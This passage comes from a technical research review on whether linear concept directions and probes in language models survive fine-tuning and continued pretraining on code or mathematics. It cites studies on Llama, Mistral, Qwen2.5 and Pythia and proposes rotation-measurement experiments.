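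Its results are still useful for planning a comparison. Each test used a direction to pick the correct program from four candidates, so chance accuracy is 25%. On BigCodeBench, a set of tasks that call external libraries, the best method was a difference of means averaged over the program's tokens. Its accuracy was 73.5% in Mistral, a general-purpose model, and 71.2% to 77.4% in the code models. A model therefore doesn't need specialised code training to have a usable direction.

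The direction depended heavily on the programs used to fit it. When Ribeiro and colleagues fitted it on another collection, MBPP+, accuracy on BigCodeBench fell to 36.3% in Mistral and 41.3% in CodeLlama. When they fitted it on synthetic tasks, accuracy was between 16.3% and 28.4% in all four models. Fitting on pairs that differed only in the fault didn't solve the problem. A comparison between a base model and its descendant should therefore use more than one collection of programs.

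Steering along a direction linked to correctness may not produce better code. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) found correctness-related information in six diffusion code models, which refine a whole text in steps, but steering did not reliably improve the code.

### Indirect evidence from fine-tuned descendants

The nearest results come from studies of fine-tuning and other post-training, which usually uses far less new text than continued pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. A prompt might place the apple in box F, list the contents of six other boxes, and end with a question about what box F contains. They found 72 attention heads that could do the task with every other head's output replaced by its average.

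| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the same 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues found that the two arithmetic models each used 175 heads, roughly the original set plus new ones. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its answers. This suggests that the models' coordinates still matched reasonably well, because Llama-7B's later layers could use the copied vectors without rotation. But the study examined only one mechanism after narrow fine-tuning, and it did not measure angles between concept directions.

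*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its Instruct version, which Yang and colleagues had trained on about 2.5 million worked solutions, among other data. The direction separating safe from unsafe requests rotated by 34 degrees between the two, compared with 17 to 24 degrees for instruction tuning in the three general-purpose families. The frozen probe's AUROC hardly changed, going from 0.878 to 0.872. Heavy training on mathematics can apparently rotate the direction of an unrelated concept with little effect on its probe's performance, though one model isn't enough to attribute the larger rotation to mathematics.

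Truth probes also kept working after ordinary instruction tuning. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) applied probes trained on the Mistral-7B base model to its Instruct version. They were 89% to 99% accurate on four sets of statements, and on two of those sets they were more accurate than probes trained on the Instruct model.

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared Vicuna-7B with descendants trained to process images. For each attention head, they measured how accurately a probe separated truthful answers from false ones. Even when the two models being compared were probed on different datasets, these accuracies correlated at 0.51 to 0.64 between Vicuna and its descendants, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 between Vicuna and an unrelated Mistral model. The same heads tended to carry information about truthfulness in Vicuna and its descendants, but the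 directions within each head could still have changed.

*Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) found that persona vectors from Llama-2-7b-chat also steered a version of the model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions, even when the prompts were in Chinese. The fine-tuning used LoRA, so this result is weak evidence about full pretraining on Chinese.

Evidence on feature dictionaries is also limited to chat models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* summarises work by Kissane and colleagues, who found that a dictionary from the Mistral-7B base model preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own dictionary did. But a dictionary from the Gemma 2B base model reconstructed the Gemma 2B chat model poorly.

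### What released pairs cannot show

When only the two endpoints are available, a 60-degree turn could reflect a sudden jump when the learning rate rose again or a slow drift over the whole run. The direction could also have moved further and partly returned. Olmo 3's public mid-training checkpoints avoid this problem, but the five lineages above are mostly available only as finished models.

If a concept direction rotated, the cause would be unclear, because data, learning rate, context length, position encoding and training task often changed together. A test on programs is in-domain for a code model but less so for its base, so a frozen probe's score on Code Llama means little without a refitted probe's score for comparison.

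If a probe for a code concept performs much worse on a code-trained model, that is weak evidence that the code training caused the drop, because code probes transferred poorly even between the two Pythia models in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

### A base-and-descendant test

The cheapest useful test needs no new training. Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B have the same width and depth, so a researcher can compare their directions at every layer. The concepts should include some from each new domain and some from neither:

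| Concept | Domain | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Program correctness | Code | Programs and copies with one fault |
| Arithmetic truth | Mathematics | "17 + 25 = 42" and "17 + 25 = 43" |
| Factual truth | Neither | True and false statements about cities |
| Harmfulness | Neither | Safe and unsafe requests with the same alarming words |
| Length | Control | Short and long sentences |

Each concept should have the same number of examples and, as far as possible, a similar AUROC and noise ceiling in the base model. The researcher would compute difference-of-means directions, their cosines before and after Procrustes alignment, and the scores of frozen and refitted probes. She should divide both models' coordinates by the base model's standard deviations, because a few large coordinates can dominate the raw cosines. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its successors, this made raw cosines range from 0.63 to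 0.99 across splits of the same data. It is also safer to read activations at the tokens of the text than where the model forms its answer. *Represented but misread* found that, in four of six model families, even newly trained probes recovered less information at the answer position after post-training.

Let θ(c, m) be the angle between concept c's direction in Qwen2.5 and in descendant m, after correcting for noise. The effect of code training on program correctness is then roughly

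[θ(program, Coder) − θ(city, Coder)] − [θ(program, Math) − θ(city, Math)]

Suppose the program direction turns by 50 degrees in Coder and 35 in Math, while the city direction turns by 40 and 30. The program direction then turns 10 degrees more than the city direction in Coder and 5 degrees more in Math, a difference of 5 degrees. Subtracting the city angle removes drift that affects both concepts equally, and subtracting the Math result accounts for program directions being less stable in general. The estimate is still rough, because Coder had several times as much data as Math and its mix included the mathematics corpus.

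To establish the cause, a researcher has to train copies of one model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a similar design, training the same 1.3-billion-parameter model separately on several mathematics corpora for 150 billion tokens each. Far fewer tokens may be enough. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) adapted each starting checkpoint separately to mathematics, code and German, with and without replay, using about 500 million tokens per run.

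Pythia-1B would be a convenient starting point. The researcher would continue training one copy on code, one on mathematics and one on the original data, with the same learning rate, number of tokens and position encoding. They would save about 20 checkpoints per run and repeat all three runs with a second seed. Each run would take roughly seven hours on one A100 GPU at 40% of its peak speed, so all six would take less than two days.

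If the concept directions rotated as much in the copy trained on the original data as in the others, the likely cause would be raising the learning rate again. If the program-correctness direction rotated more in the code run than in the other two, while the city direction rotated equally in all three, the code data would be responsible.

Pythia also has a mathematical descendant that could allow comparison on a larger scale. *ProofNet* (2023) introduces ProofGPT, two models that started from Pythia weights and were trained further on mathematical text. If those starting weights match the public Pythia release, a researcher could compare how far concept directions rotate during this further training with how far they rotate between checkpoints of the original run.
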